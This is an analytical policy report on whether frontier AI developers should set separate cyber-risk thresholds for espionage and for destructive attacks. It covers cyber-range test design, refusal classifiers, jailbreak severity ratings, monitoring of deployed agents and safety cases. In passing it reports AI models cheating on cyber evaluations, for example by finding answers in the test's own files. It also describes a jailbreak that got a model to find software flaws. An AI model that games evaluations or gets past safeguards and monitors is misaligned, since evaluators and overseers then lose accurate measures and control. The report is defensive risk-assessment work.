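The result is less informative about whether to set one threshold or two. Zero Energy's target is a company with secret research, which is a natural target for spies. But *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) states that the range is meant to test whether a model can discover and exploit a path through the network, so it tests access. Zero Energy also no longer distinguishes between the strongest models, because both versions of Astra solved it every time. Even if AISI had built a matching range for destructive attacks, perfect scores on both would not show whether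 the models were better at espionage or at destruction.

### Staying unnoticed

Irregular separately scores evasion, an ability that matters a great deal to spies. It tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with three sets of challenges. FrontierCyber uses real systems with no planted flaws, CyScenarioBench consists of long attacks with several stages, and the Atomic Challenges are short tasks in three areas, one of which is evasion.

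| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved out of 226 | 34 | 86 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on most of these measures, but hardly better at evasion. It solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once, and the two it never solved must have been evasion tasks, since it succeeded every time in the other two areas. This uneven improvement is the best evidence in these results that evaluators can separate one hacking skill from the rest, and that the skill does not automatically improve with general ability.

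The evidence is limited because only a few of the 22 challenges, which span three areas, test evasion. Irregular also doesn't describe the tasks in enough detail for outsiders to know what the models had to evade or for how long. Criminals and saboteurs hide too, so evasion isn't specific to espionage. A separate evasion score would help an assessor judge how long an intruder could stay undetected, but not what the intruder would eventually do.

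Most cyber ranges measure how well a model avoids detection poorly or not at all. AISI acknowledges that its earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalties for triggering alerts. A model that set off a hundred alarms on its way to the database would get the same score as one that set off none. In real espionage, those alarms could end the operation the same day, when an undetected spy might have kept access for years.

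A noisy model in such a range may be unable to work quietly, or it may have had no reason to. Evaluators can find out which only if they tell the model that detection ends the run and then enforce that rule. In April, AISI said it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has some automated controls but still lacks the human team.

Another problem is that espionage can last far longer than a test. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run lasted five hours and 18 minutes, while Volt Typhoon kept access to some American networks for at least five years. In that time, a company replaces computers, changes passwords, updates software and hires new security staff. Testing a model on a range where nothing changes cannot show whether it would keep its access through those changes.

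### Causing damage

On an office network, a test of whether a model can gain access already covers most of the danger of a destructive attack, even if the test doesn't include destroying anything. The main ability it leaves out is finding and disabling the backups.

The gap is much larger on industrial equipment, because changing a setting may not have the effect the attacker wants. Triton's operators had reached a plant's safety system when their own errors apparently shut the plant down. A range that ends when the model changes a setting would have counted their attack as a success.

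To test for physical damage, a cyber range needs a simulated process that responds realistically. It should calculate what happens to the water or the trains, and let safety systems intervene and simulated operators take over by hand. Success would depend on the effect, such as how long the trains stopped, instead of the command the model sent.

Frenos scored plans for attacking industrial systems, which didn't require a simulation. Its tests come closer to measuring destructive ability than capture-the-flag tasks do, but they don't test whether a model can carry out the plan.

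### A test with one network and two goals

A better test would give a model the same network and starting point every time and change only the goal. The design below is an inference from gaps in existing tests, and no evaluator named here has proposed it in full.

Suppose evaluators build a simulated railway company with an office network, a freight database, signalling computers and trains that respond to the signals. The model can reach the database and the signalling computers only through one administrator's account. The evaluators tell the model to copy next week's military freight lists in a random half of the runs, and to stop the trains on one line for six hours in the other half. They record how often the model reaches the account and, separately, how often it achieves its goal from there.

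Two invented models show why the separate record is useful. Each gets 100 runs with each goal.

| | Reaches the account, with either goal | Then copies the lists | Then stops the trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 of 100 | 54 of 60 | 18 of 60 |
| Model B | 10 of 100 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Model A looks more dangerous for both purposes if we count total successes. It copies the lists 54 times to Model B's five, and stops the trains 18 times to Model B's eight. But Model B may be more useful for sabotage to someone who already has the administrator's account. An ordinary range would hide this, just as Cooling Tower's office sections hid how well the earlier Mythos Preview could handle industrial equipment. Ten runs that reach the account are too few for a firm judgement, so the evaluators should also start some runs from the account. AISI plans something similar for the next version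 of Zero Energy, with one starting point outside the network and another inside.

Matching the difficulty of the two goals is the hardest part. Experts' predictions of difficulty aren't reliable enough. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular had classed as hard but 30% of those it had classed as medium, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. Instead of relying on predictions, the evaluators could time human specialists attempting both goals from the administrator's account, and adjust the network until both take about the same time.

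Matching the difficulty of the two tasks also hides how much harder one may be in practice. If stopping trains is much harder than copying files, an artificially easy signalling system will make the model look more dangerous than it is. The matched version shows whether a model is better at one purpose than the performance of human specialists would suggest. To estimate the risk to a real railway, evaluators also need a version with realistic defences for both tasks. A company should use the realistic version to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the matched version to decide whether to set two thresholds.

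Detection should affect the two scores differently. A human security team, or an automated substitute, would watch the network and remove the model if they found it. For the spying goal, the evaluators would count a run as successful only if the model copied the lists unnoticed, and would then measure how long it kept its access through password changes and software updates. For the destructive goal, a run would succeed if the model stopped the trains before the defenders could prevent it. Detection after that would not affect the score, since the stoppage would be obvious anyway.

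Several other precautions would make the comparison fairer:

- Both goals need the same budget. AISI has found that letting models use more computing power changes their measured ability, so a larger budget for one goal could create a false difference.
- People need to check how the model succeeded. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the freight lists in the test's own files has not shown that it can spy.
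- The test needs many different networks. Running one railway 42 times shows how well a model attacks that railway, but its signalling system may happen to be unusually easy. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes an automated system that has built 1,148 ranges from 287 attack sequences, varying the size of the network and the length of the attack. It would need realistic physical processes to be useful here.

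Two further sets of tasks would measure abilities that a range barely tests. In the first, the model gets a large archive of invented emails and must find a few facts that an intelligence agency would want, such as the date of a troop movement. False discoveries should lower the score, because Claude gave the hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign many worthless results. Most strong models will probably do well, but the score would still help an assessor estimate how many more targets a spy agency could handle with the same staff.

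In the second set, the model gets the plans of an invented plant and has to predict, for example, which tank overflows first if one pump stops, which safety system reacts, and what the operators see. A simulation of the plant provides the correct answers. The model does not have to break into anything, so these tasks could identify a model that can help cause damage even if it fails every test of access. A high score would show how much the model could help someone who already had control of the plant. It would not by itself prove harmful intent or even much danger, because a good engineer would also do well.

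The evaluators would then compare results across perhaps ten models of different strengths. If the models ranked in nearly the same order on both goals and on the industrial tasks, a single threshold would lose little information. If some models were far better at stopping trains than expected from their hacking scores, the case for a separate threshold would be much stronger. With 42 runs for each goal, ten models would need 840 runs, which would cost about $71,000 to $141,000 at $85 to $168 each. Hiring the specialists needed to build a convincing railway would probably cost more.

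## Whether the two call for different safeguards

Even if a fair test showed that some models were much better at destructive attacks, such as stopping trains, than at espionage, such as copying freight lists, a second threshold would have no practical effect unless the developer treated those models differently. OpenAI's Astra, the company's first model rated Critical for cyber, is the best-documented example of what happens when a model reaches a cyber threshold.

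### The disasters OpenAI planned for

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists three catastrophes that the company used to plan its safeguards: an exploit that can spread by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. None of them is specifically about stealing secrets. The first could serve any purpose, the second is a destructive attack, and the third is most naturally read as a theft of money.

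The safeguards still protect against much espionage because they mostly block earlier steps in an attack, such as finding unknown flaws and attacking well-protected targets. But an assessor who works through only these three scenarios doesn't have to check whether the safeguards would stop a patient spy who gets in with stolen passwords, or one who already has the files and wants help reading them. Adding a fourth scenario for espionage would fix this without a second threshold.

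### Refusals and classifiers

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests. In tests with prompts designed to get around that training, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A fast classifier also picks out conversations about cyber or biology and passes them to a slower model, which can block the answer. For users without special approval, this system also restricts large-scale automated searches for flaws.

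Anthropic published a more detailed list in July 2026 for its model Claude Fable 5. It sorts cyber requests into four groups. The table covers the first three and omits the fourth, which is ordinary defensive work that the classifiers should allow. The division into columns is an inference.

| Anthropic's group | Mostly useful to spies | Mostly useful to saboteurs | Useful to both |
|---|---|---|---|
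| Prohibited | Spyware; moving stolen data out of its owner's control | Software that wipes data; manipulating power, water or transport systems | Hiding from defenders |
| High-risk dual use, blocked until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users | Security tests of core telephone networks | Security tests of industrial control systems | Breaking in; gaining more privileges; writing exploits |
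| Low-risk dual use, often allowed | Identifying people from public sources | None listed | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools can find |

Anthropic already lists theft and damage separately and blocks both. Its classifiers do not cover "general financial or crypto crimes", so the company relies partly on other safeguards to stop theft of money.

The two hazards could still justify different treatment of borderline requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

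A wide safety margin makes sense for requests about controlling industrial equipment. Missing a harmful request could lead to deaths, and most of the people wrongly blocked would be engineers whose employers can vouch for them. A wide margin makes much less sense for requests to search and translate stolen documents, because a filter strict enough to stop them would also block lawyers, historians and journalists. A company could reasonably set a wide margin for industrial control and almost none for document work, even if it thought espionage was just as harmful.

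### Verified access for defenders

Strict filters hinder people who protect networks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them have faced high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI's answer is Daybreak, a programme with two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders and Daybreak Red as the tier for advanced research with specially trained cyber models. Applicants go through identity checks, accept limits on use and sign legal attestations. Since September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, which makes their accounts harder to steal.

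The system card shows how much Blue changes what Astra will do:

| Type of request | Astra, standard access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
| Simulated attacks to test a client's defences | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

Even with Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests, which include bypassing logins and combining exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model available through Red, completed 95% on the same kind of test. OpenAI has since added a newer model, which its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to stay within the scope researchers set.

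The tiers divide users by how advanced their work is and whether they have permission to do it. Red mostly adds help with gaining access, which spies and saboteurs both need. Splitting these tiers into separate ones for spying and sabotage would do little for defenders either. A tester hired by the railway has to show that an intruder could reach the freight database or the signals, which the tester can do without taking the real freight lists or stopping a train.

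Operational technology is the exception. A company could require anyone who wants help testing industrial controls to prove a connection with the plant's owner, on top of the usual checks. This requirement would not affect security consultants who work on office networks. Safeguards would then differ, but more by the type of equipment than by the intruder's purpose.

### What a provider can see

The most serious practical objection to any rule based on purpose is that an AI company can see what users request but not why. Anthropic largely concedes this when it describes legitimate high-risk work as differing from harmful work in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign exploited this uncertainty by posing as security testers.

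The reply is that during a long operation, the provider sees some of the same clues that a victim's defenders use. The target may be a foreign ministry or a water company with no visible connection to the user, and the tools may be built to copy files quietly or to erase them. The final steps are often the clearest evidence.

An example with invented numbers shows how much such evidence could help. Suppose that 100 of every million requests about industrial equipment come from attackers. A classifier that catches 95% of the attackers' requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. If evidence about the target cuts the rate of wrong flags to 0.05%, only about 500 harmless requests are flagged, and roughly one flag in six is correct. A team of human reviewers could check the roughly 600 flags that remain,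 but not the original 10,000.

This evidence is better at showing that an intrusion is unauthorised than at showing its purpose. A saboteur can carry out the last and most revealing step without the model's help. But a company often doesn't need to know the purpose, because it should block any unauthorised intrusion.

Purpose matters more to how a company monitors accounts. OpenAI judges risk across whole operations and campaigns because a user can combine steps that look harmless into something harmful. It can respond by monitoring an account more closely, applying stricter refusals, removing access to advanced cyber abilities or banning the user.

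Those reviews need records covering a long period to detect espionage, because a campaign may continue for months across several accounts. A late ban still protects the files and victims the spy has not reached. Reviews for sabotage need to be fast, since a ban the day after a blackout is too late to prevent it. A company might therefore keep and link records for longer to detect espionage, and pause any session that touches live industrial equipment to prevent sabotage. However, longer records also expose more of what innocent users have written.

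OpenAI now also monitors Astra's own behaviour when customers use it, and the monitoring system can pause a conversation over either data theft or destructive changes. The system runs while the agent works, and OpenAI warns that harm can therefore occur before it intervenes. That delay is probably a bigger problem for sudden damage than for a long theft.

### How Anthropic rates jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Developers have no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is, and this caused disruption in June 2026. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws. The American government then imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic found that weaker models could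 identify the same flaws. It trained a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls on June 30.

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, written with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, runs from 0 to 4. It adds up scores for four things:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
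- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill someone needs to turn it into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the method.

None of the four criteria measures the attacker's purpose. A jailbreak that helps expert spies and one that helps expert saboteurs would get the same score if they were equally useful, broad, easy and well known. Consequences affect the rating only slightly, through the top score for capability gain, which refers to "severe consequences if misused". *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples at the two ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates 4, and help with a simple attack found in common tutorials rates 0.

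The breadth score could also understate the danger of a narrow but deadly jailbreak. One that only unlocked help with poisoning a town's water would lose points because it worked on a single type of task. Anthropic allows for this by treating the total score as a minimum, which its staff can raise if they think it understates the danger.

Harm affects how quickly Anthropic responds. It promises to start fixing the most severe jailbreaks immediately, and its example is one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banking systems. A jailbreak that spies were using against a dozen foreign ministries might deserve an equally fast response, but staff can't tell from the example whether it should get one.

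OpenAI's outside testers also use a measure that doesn't account for an attack's purpose. They check which forbidden requests a jailbreak unlocks, then run ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, to judge how much ability the model keeps. ExploitBench could understate the danger of a jailbreak that made Astra better at explaining how to wreck pumps without affecting its exploit writing.

### If someone steals the model

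A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters, account checks or monitoring. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists stronger protection and encryption of Astra's weights among the first steps the company took when it could not rule out a Critical rating.

Google recommends Security Level 2+ for models that reach its cyber threshold. This is a fairly moderate level of protection, based on a scale by the research organisation RAND, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google recommends Level 3 or 4 for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research. It accepts that a cyber model might interest well-resourced states, but argues that higher security is probably not worth the harm to innovation, given "the potential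 for automated cyber-defense and social adaptation".

Automated defence should help against both espionage and destructive attack to the extent that it closes the routes attackers use to get in. It helps less against spies who are already inside, because closing the route they used does not remove them. It may also be slow to reach operational technology such as power stations, which owners can't easily take offline to update.

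Social adaptation works less well against espionage because people change their habits after harm they can see. A wave of blackouts would push utilities to disconnect exposed equipment and practise manual control, but undetected thefts, like those in Night Dragon's early years, would prompt no response. General warnings can supply some of the pressure to adapt. Constantin reports that after Astra's success in Zero Energy, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. But the organisations that act on such advice may not be the ones with intruders in their networks.

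Adaptation has a different weakness against destructive attacks, because the first one may kill people before anyone adapts. Google's argument is most convincing for damage to ordinary office computers, which owners notice quickly and can often repair from backups. It is less convincing for secret collection and physical damage.

Defences against some chemical and biological weapons are hard to build, but Google still recommends the same Level 2+ there because the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it. That reasoning doesn't apply to espionage, since foreign intelligence agencies are among the most likely thieves of a model and would have plenty of use for one that searches and sorts stolen secrets. The extra measures in Level 2+, however, are aimed at insiders and non-state groups.

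The counterargument is that a state may not need to steal anything. If open models trail the best closed ones by about seven months, as they did in AISI's tests in July, a theft gives an agency a temporary lead. That lead could still be valuable, because the agency might use those seven months to enter networks and then stay in them for years. Google also says its actual security may often exceed the recommended minimum.

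A company can't secure a model's espionage and destructive abilities separately, because both are in the same weights. The weights need whatever protection the more demanding hazard requires, so two thresholds would change weight security only if a model crossed the threshold for that hazard but not the other. By Google's reasoning, the case for espionage being the more demanding hazard is stronger than most frameworks' emphasis on destruction would suggest.

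### Warnings and time to patch

Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, to share its threat reports before publication, and to take part in a federal clearinghouse for software flaws. These promises do not include warning likely victims directly.

Such warnings would differ between the two hazards, and a company could easily tailor them. Before releasing a model with strong skills in industrial systems, it could alert power and water companies and the makers of their equipment. For a model that was especially good at quiet collection, it could alert ministries, defence contractors and telephone companies. If a company discovers an intrusion, it needs to give warning immediately when the intruder might be a saboteur, but when the intruder is a spy, defenders may prefer to find every foothold before they reveal what they know. People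 whose records the spy has taken also need to be told, even though they have no network to defend.

Delaying a release gives software makers time to fix flaws before attackers have the model. Spies and saboteurs can usually exploit the same flaws, so the delay would normally be the same length for both. It might need to be longer if a model found many flaws in industrial controllers, since owners take longer to update them. A longer delay would do little about spies who had already broken in.

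OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, mainly to strengthen its own safeguards. It then limited Astra's advanced cyber work to a small group of testers before extending it to Daybreak Blue. OpenAI told the software's maintainers about the flaws Astra had found, but withheld the product names because some systems might still be unpatched when the model came out. A developer that wanted patching to determine the release date would have to write that condition into its threshold.

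### Government customers

Purpose already matters most in usage policies. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has separate bans on disrupting critical infrastructure and on making tools to intercept communications without the system owner's permission. But Anthropic may agree to different terms with certain government customers, to suit their public mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate.

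For example, Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, from the time of its Claude 3 models, allowed selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis but kept the ban on malicious cyber operations. The permitted analysis included identifying covert sabotage campaigns and providing early warning of military action.

The exception for intelligence analysis was narrower than a rule that permits spying and forbids sabotage, because it covered only work on information that an agency already has. Breaking into a foreign ministry to get more would presumably count as a malicious cyber operation, whether the agency wanted to read the files or erase them. The exception also applied only to models at a lower safety level under Anthropic's policy of the time. The current policy doesn't repeat the exception or guarantee that the cyber ban applies to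 every government contract, so an auditor would need to see the contracts.

Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US Department of War left open whether espionage and destructive attack call for different safeguards. According to AI Spectrum India's *Anthropic reaffirms US defence commitment after cutting off China-linked access*, the company supported lawful foreign intelligence but refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Destructive cyberattack was not one of the two. The article also says defence and intelligence agencies use Claude for "cyber operations", which could mean defence, intelligence collection or attack.

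The dispute distinguished spying on foreigners from spying on a country's own people. Companies word that distinction differently. An earlier Gizmodo article, *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*, notes that OpenAI's policy restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which might still permit monitoring that the law allows.

These exceptions depend on who the customer is and what the law allows it to do, whereas a capability threshold depends on what the model can do, which is the same for every customer. A developer can still attach rules about government use to the threshold. If the developer exempts foreign intelligence work, it should specify whether the exemption covers breaking into systems as well as analysing the data taken from them, and whether an agency may keep its access for a later attack.

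## Ways to write the threshold, compared

A drafter who accepts that spies and saboteurs share most of their skills but do different kinds of harm can write the threshold in several ways. The options include a single threshold for all serious cyber capability, separate thresholds for espionage and destructive attack, a threshold for access with scenarios above it, and a threshold for particular targets. The sample clauses below contain invented percentages, and no company uses their wording.

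### One threshold for all serious capability

> A model crosses this threshold if it can gain administrator control of a well-defended company network, without human help, in at least 50% of test runs. The developer then limits advanced cyber work to vetted users.

OpenAI uses this design, since neither its High nor its Critical level depends on the user's purpose. It does not release a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, even if the company has no plans to release it.

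An assessor only needs evidence of access, which most existing tests provide. The drawback is that the developer treats a model that can stop trains the same as one that can only copy files.

### Two separate thresholds

> The model crosses the collection threshold if, in at least 40% of test runs, it enters a well-defended network and copies specified secret files without alerting the defenders. The developer then links and reviews suspicious accounts over at least a year. The model crosses the destructive-effects threshold if, in at least 20% of test runs, it enters a well-defended network and stops the equipment that network controls for six hours. The developer then refuses to give unvetted users any help with operational technology.

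None of the company frameworks compared earlier has a pair like this. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published work. The team, led by the research organisation SaferAI, built nine models of how AI could increase the losses from cyberattacks. Two cover sabotage of infrastructure, at small and large facilities, and another covers espionage by a leading state. Each model multiplies estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker each year, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack to get an expected annual loss.

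This shows that analysts can describe the two hazards separately, but Murray and colleagues do not propose separate thresholds. They based all nine models on the same two benchmarks, one of hacking puzzles and the other of flaws in real software. Neither benchmark tests whether an AI model can sort stolen secrets or stop a pump, so the separation came from experts' judgement rather than test results.

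### Access first, then scenarios

> In step one, the developer tests whether the model can gain an administrator's control of a well-defended network in at least 50% of test runs, or stop a simulated plant in at least 50% of runs that start with control of the plant's computers. If it can do either, the developer applies basic safeguards and goes on to step two, which assesses at least two scenarios with those safeguards in place. In one, a foreign agency steals secrets from many ministries over a year. In the other, a small group halts a country's rail freight for a week. If the model would still make either scenario substantially more likely, the developer adds safeguards against that scenario before release.

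The Frontier Model Forum describes the same sequence in general terms. It says frameworks typically start with an "enabling capability threshold", and a model that crosses it must then meet a second standard for safe release or further training. The Forum does not suggest using the second standard to separate espionage from destructive attack.

Meta's approach is also close. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, takes an "outcomes-led approach" and defines catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and two other areas. The earlier *Frontier AI Framework* listed threat scenarios under each outcome, but its cyber outcomes were break-ins and fraud, so Meta did not use this structure to separate spying from damage.

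The reason to add scenarios is that capability thresholds alone can miss how people will use a model after its release, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. But scenarios require more judgement, as any outcome threshold does.

The second half of step one is meant to catch models that could help groups like CyberAv3ngers, which found controllers open to the internet and mainly needed help with the equipment. If step one tested only access, a model that was useless at breaking in but very good at damaging pumps would never reach step two.

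### Thresholds set by target

> A model crosses this threshold if it substantially helps people enter, monitor or interfere with a listed system, whatever their purpose. The list covers nuclear command and early warning, air defence, and the operational technology of power, water and railways.

This design follows from the risk of escalation, because a government that finds an intruder in its nuclear command system may respond before it learns the intruder's purpose.

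*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) offers some support for making the target part of a threshold. It defines a cyber risk by its attacker, method and target, and treats each combination as a capability threshold that the model must stay below. Its main example is a model that helps someone without technical expertise find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. However, it does not propose a list of protected systems, and its targets range from well-defended infrastructure to soft targets.

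A threshold that lists specific systems misses many attacks. The thefts from the Office of Personnel Management and through SolarWinds mostly involved office systems, so a model that made such thefts easy would not cross this threshold. A developer would need a general threshold as well. The developer would also have to test the model on simulations of the listed systems, and a private company is unlikely to know enough about nuclear command systems to simulate them realistically.

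### Two models under the four designs

Suppose evaluators give two models the same network and two goals, copying secret files and shutting down equipment. These are not Models A and B from the earlier railway test. Each model has a 0.6 chance of gaining access.

Once inside, Model A has a 0.9 chance of collecting the files and a 0.1 chance of causing the damage. Its overall chance of success is therefore 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for collection and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for damage. Model B has a 0.5 chance of each once inside, so its overall chance is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for each.

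Murray and colleagues likewise multiply the chances that each step of an attack succeeds. This works even when the steps are related, because the chance of each later step is estimated assuming the earlier steps succeeded.

The table applies the percentages from the sample clauses. For step two of the access-first design, the 40% and 20% lines stand in for the assessor's judgement. For the target design, a 20% chance of access to a listed system counts as substantial help.

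| Design | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | Crosses it | Crosses it |
| Two thresholds | Crosses collection only | Crosses destructive effects only |
| Access first, then scenarios | Crosses access, then collection | Crosses access, then damage |
| Set by target | Crosses it only if the network is on the list | Crosses it only if the network is on the list |

With a single threshold or a target list, the developer treats the two models alike. With two thresholds, Model A gets closer account reviews and Model B gets limits on industrial work, but neither gets the other's safeguards. With the access-first approach, both get the basic safeguards, plus extra ones for what each does best.

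A developer could derive the 40% and 20% lines from how much risk it would tolerate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that a limit on risk can help a developer decide where to set a capability threshold. Suppose a developer would tolerate one successful shutdown in ten years, and expects one serious attempt every two years to get past its safeguards. That is 0.1 successes for 0.5 attempts a year, so the line for shutdowns is 20%. If it would tolerate two successful thefts a year and expects five attempts, the line for collection is 40%.

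These lines depend heavily on the expected number of attempts. If the developer expected twice as many attempts of each kind, both lines would halve, and Model B would cross both. Experts are also least reliable at estimating this number. In Murray and colleagues' study, their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers varied much more than their estimates of the chance of success.

Destructive attack can be Model A's greater risk even though theft is more likely to succeed. The chance of success is 0.54 for theft and 0.06 for damage, which is nine times lower. If equal numbers of people attempt each, damage is the greater risk whenever one successful destructive attack does more than nine times as much harm as one successful theft. The insurance estimate for NotPetya is more than nine times the estimate for SolarWinds, although these estimates leave out most of the harm from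 spying.

### When splitting adds nothing

The gap between a model's two results equals its chance of access multiplied by the difference between its two later chances. For Model A, that is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If a newer model had the same 0.6 chance of access but later chances of 0.98 and 0.96, its results would be 0.588 and 0.576, a gap of 0.012. As both later chances approach 1, both results approach 0.6, the chance of access.

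At that point, the two thresholds measure the same thing. If the espionage line is at 40% and the damage line is at 20%, a model with more than a 40% chance of gaining access crosses both, and a model between 20% and 40% crosses only the damage line. A developer could get the same effect from a single access threshold with two levels. If both lines were at the same percentage, the second threshold would add nothing.

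The difference would also be hard to measure. If the later chances of success were 1 and 0.95, the overall chances would be 0.60 and 0.57. Evaluators measuring from start to finish would need about 4,200 runs with each goal to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

Strong models are probably close to this point already on ordinary office networks, but not necessarily on physical equipment.

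A single threshold has the opposite problem: it stops distinguishing between models when access becomes nearly certain, as happened with both versions of Astra in Zero Energy. If Models A and B were certain to gain access, a single threshold would still treat them alike, although Model A's results would be 0.9 and 0.1 and Model B's would both be 0.5. The case for a split therefore depends on how much models differ after they gain access, and better hacking ability does not weaken it.

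### Arguing that a model is below the line

A developer that decides a model is safe to release has to justify the decision. One way is to write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk from a system is acceptable. The nuclear and aviation industries already use safety cases.

The template by Goemans and colleagues starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer lists the combinations of attacker, method and target that matter, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and shows that the model performs too poorly on them to help an attacker. For novel attacks, which nobody can list in advance, the developer relies on monitoring after release and a response plan. The template also records "defeaters", reasons the argument might fail. For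 example, evaluators under commercial pressure could choose tasks that the model does badly.

An inability argument is a case that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards. One access test can support this argument for both theft and damage, because a model that depends on its own break-in can't succeed at either more often than it gains access. If its chance of gaining access is 5%, its chance of either theft or damage is at most 5%. Goemans and colleagues similarly recommend evaluating at least the "easiest" risks, those that need the least sophisticated abilities. A model that fails at those is unlikely to manage anything harder. The access test doesn't cover attackers who already have access, so the developer still needs a separate test of the model's industrial knowledge.

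Once a model can gain access, the developer can no longer argue that the model is unable to cause the harm. It has to show that its safeguards prevent the harm, which Goemans and colleagues call a control argument. Separate scenarios are more useful here because espionage and destructive attacks require different evidence. For example, a developer that has caught long-running thefts by reviewing accounts has not shown that a filter would stop a request to shut down pumps in time.

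Dividing an argument into more parts makes it harder to be confident in the whole. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small piece of a cyber safety case that holds only if all seven of its parts are true. Being 95% confident in the whole piece requires about 99.3% confidence in each part. With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the piece would fall to about 70%, assuming the doubts are independent.

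Two thresholds have a smaller effect. If a developer is 95% confident that its model is below the collection threshold and 95% confident that it is below the damage threshold, its confidence in both is between 90% and 95%. It would be near the top of that range if most of the doubt concerned the shared access test, because a mistake there would undermine both conclusions.

### Objections and replies

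Testing for a second goal would add only a few thousand dollars in computing for each model. By comparison, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Expert time is much scarcer. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each was asked for about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for a single ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, including espionage and sabotage, the researchers used an AI model to simulate the experts, and one human specialist reviewed the results.

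The access-first design limits this work because a developer can skip the scenarios for any model that fails both parts of step one. With two thresholds, the developer has to assess both hazards every time unless it screens for access first. A target list may require the most work, since each type of system needs its own simulation.

Another objection is false precision. If Model A copied the files in 54% of 42 runs, its true rate could plausibly be about 39–69%, so the evaluators could not be sure that it had crossed the 40% line. With 100 runs, the range would narrow to about 44–64%.

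Estimates of real-world risk are far less certain. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts sometimes estimated an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. In the espionage risk model, the AI systems of late 2025 reduced the expected loss. Murray and colleagues attribute that odd result partly to the simulated experts' narrow uncertainty ranges, and they advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. Goemans and colleagues wrote their threshold in words because a number would look more rigorous than anyone can yet make it.

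A success rate in a specified test can be measured, while the probability of a catastrophe is mostly a guess, so a clause can use percentages for the first and words for the second. It should also specify the number of runs and count an uncertain result as crossing the threshold. A single percentage threshold needs the same precautions, but two thresholds give the developer twice as many close results to deal with.

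Two thresholds work worst when a model falls just under both. Suppose the developer sets both at 35%. Model B, which succeeds at each goal in 30% of runs, crosses neither and gets no extra safeguards, although it takes over the network in 60% of runs. If one spy and one saboteur each used it once, and their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeded would be 51%. The same calculation gives 57% for Model A, which crosses the collection threshold.

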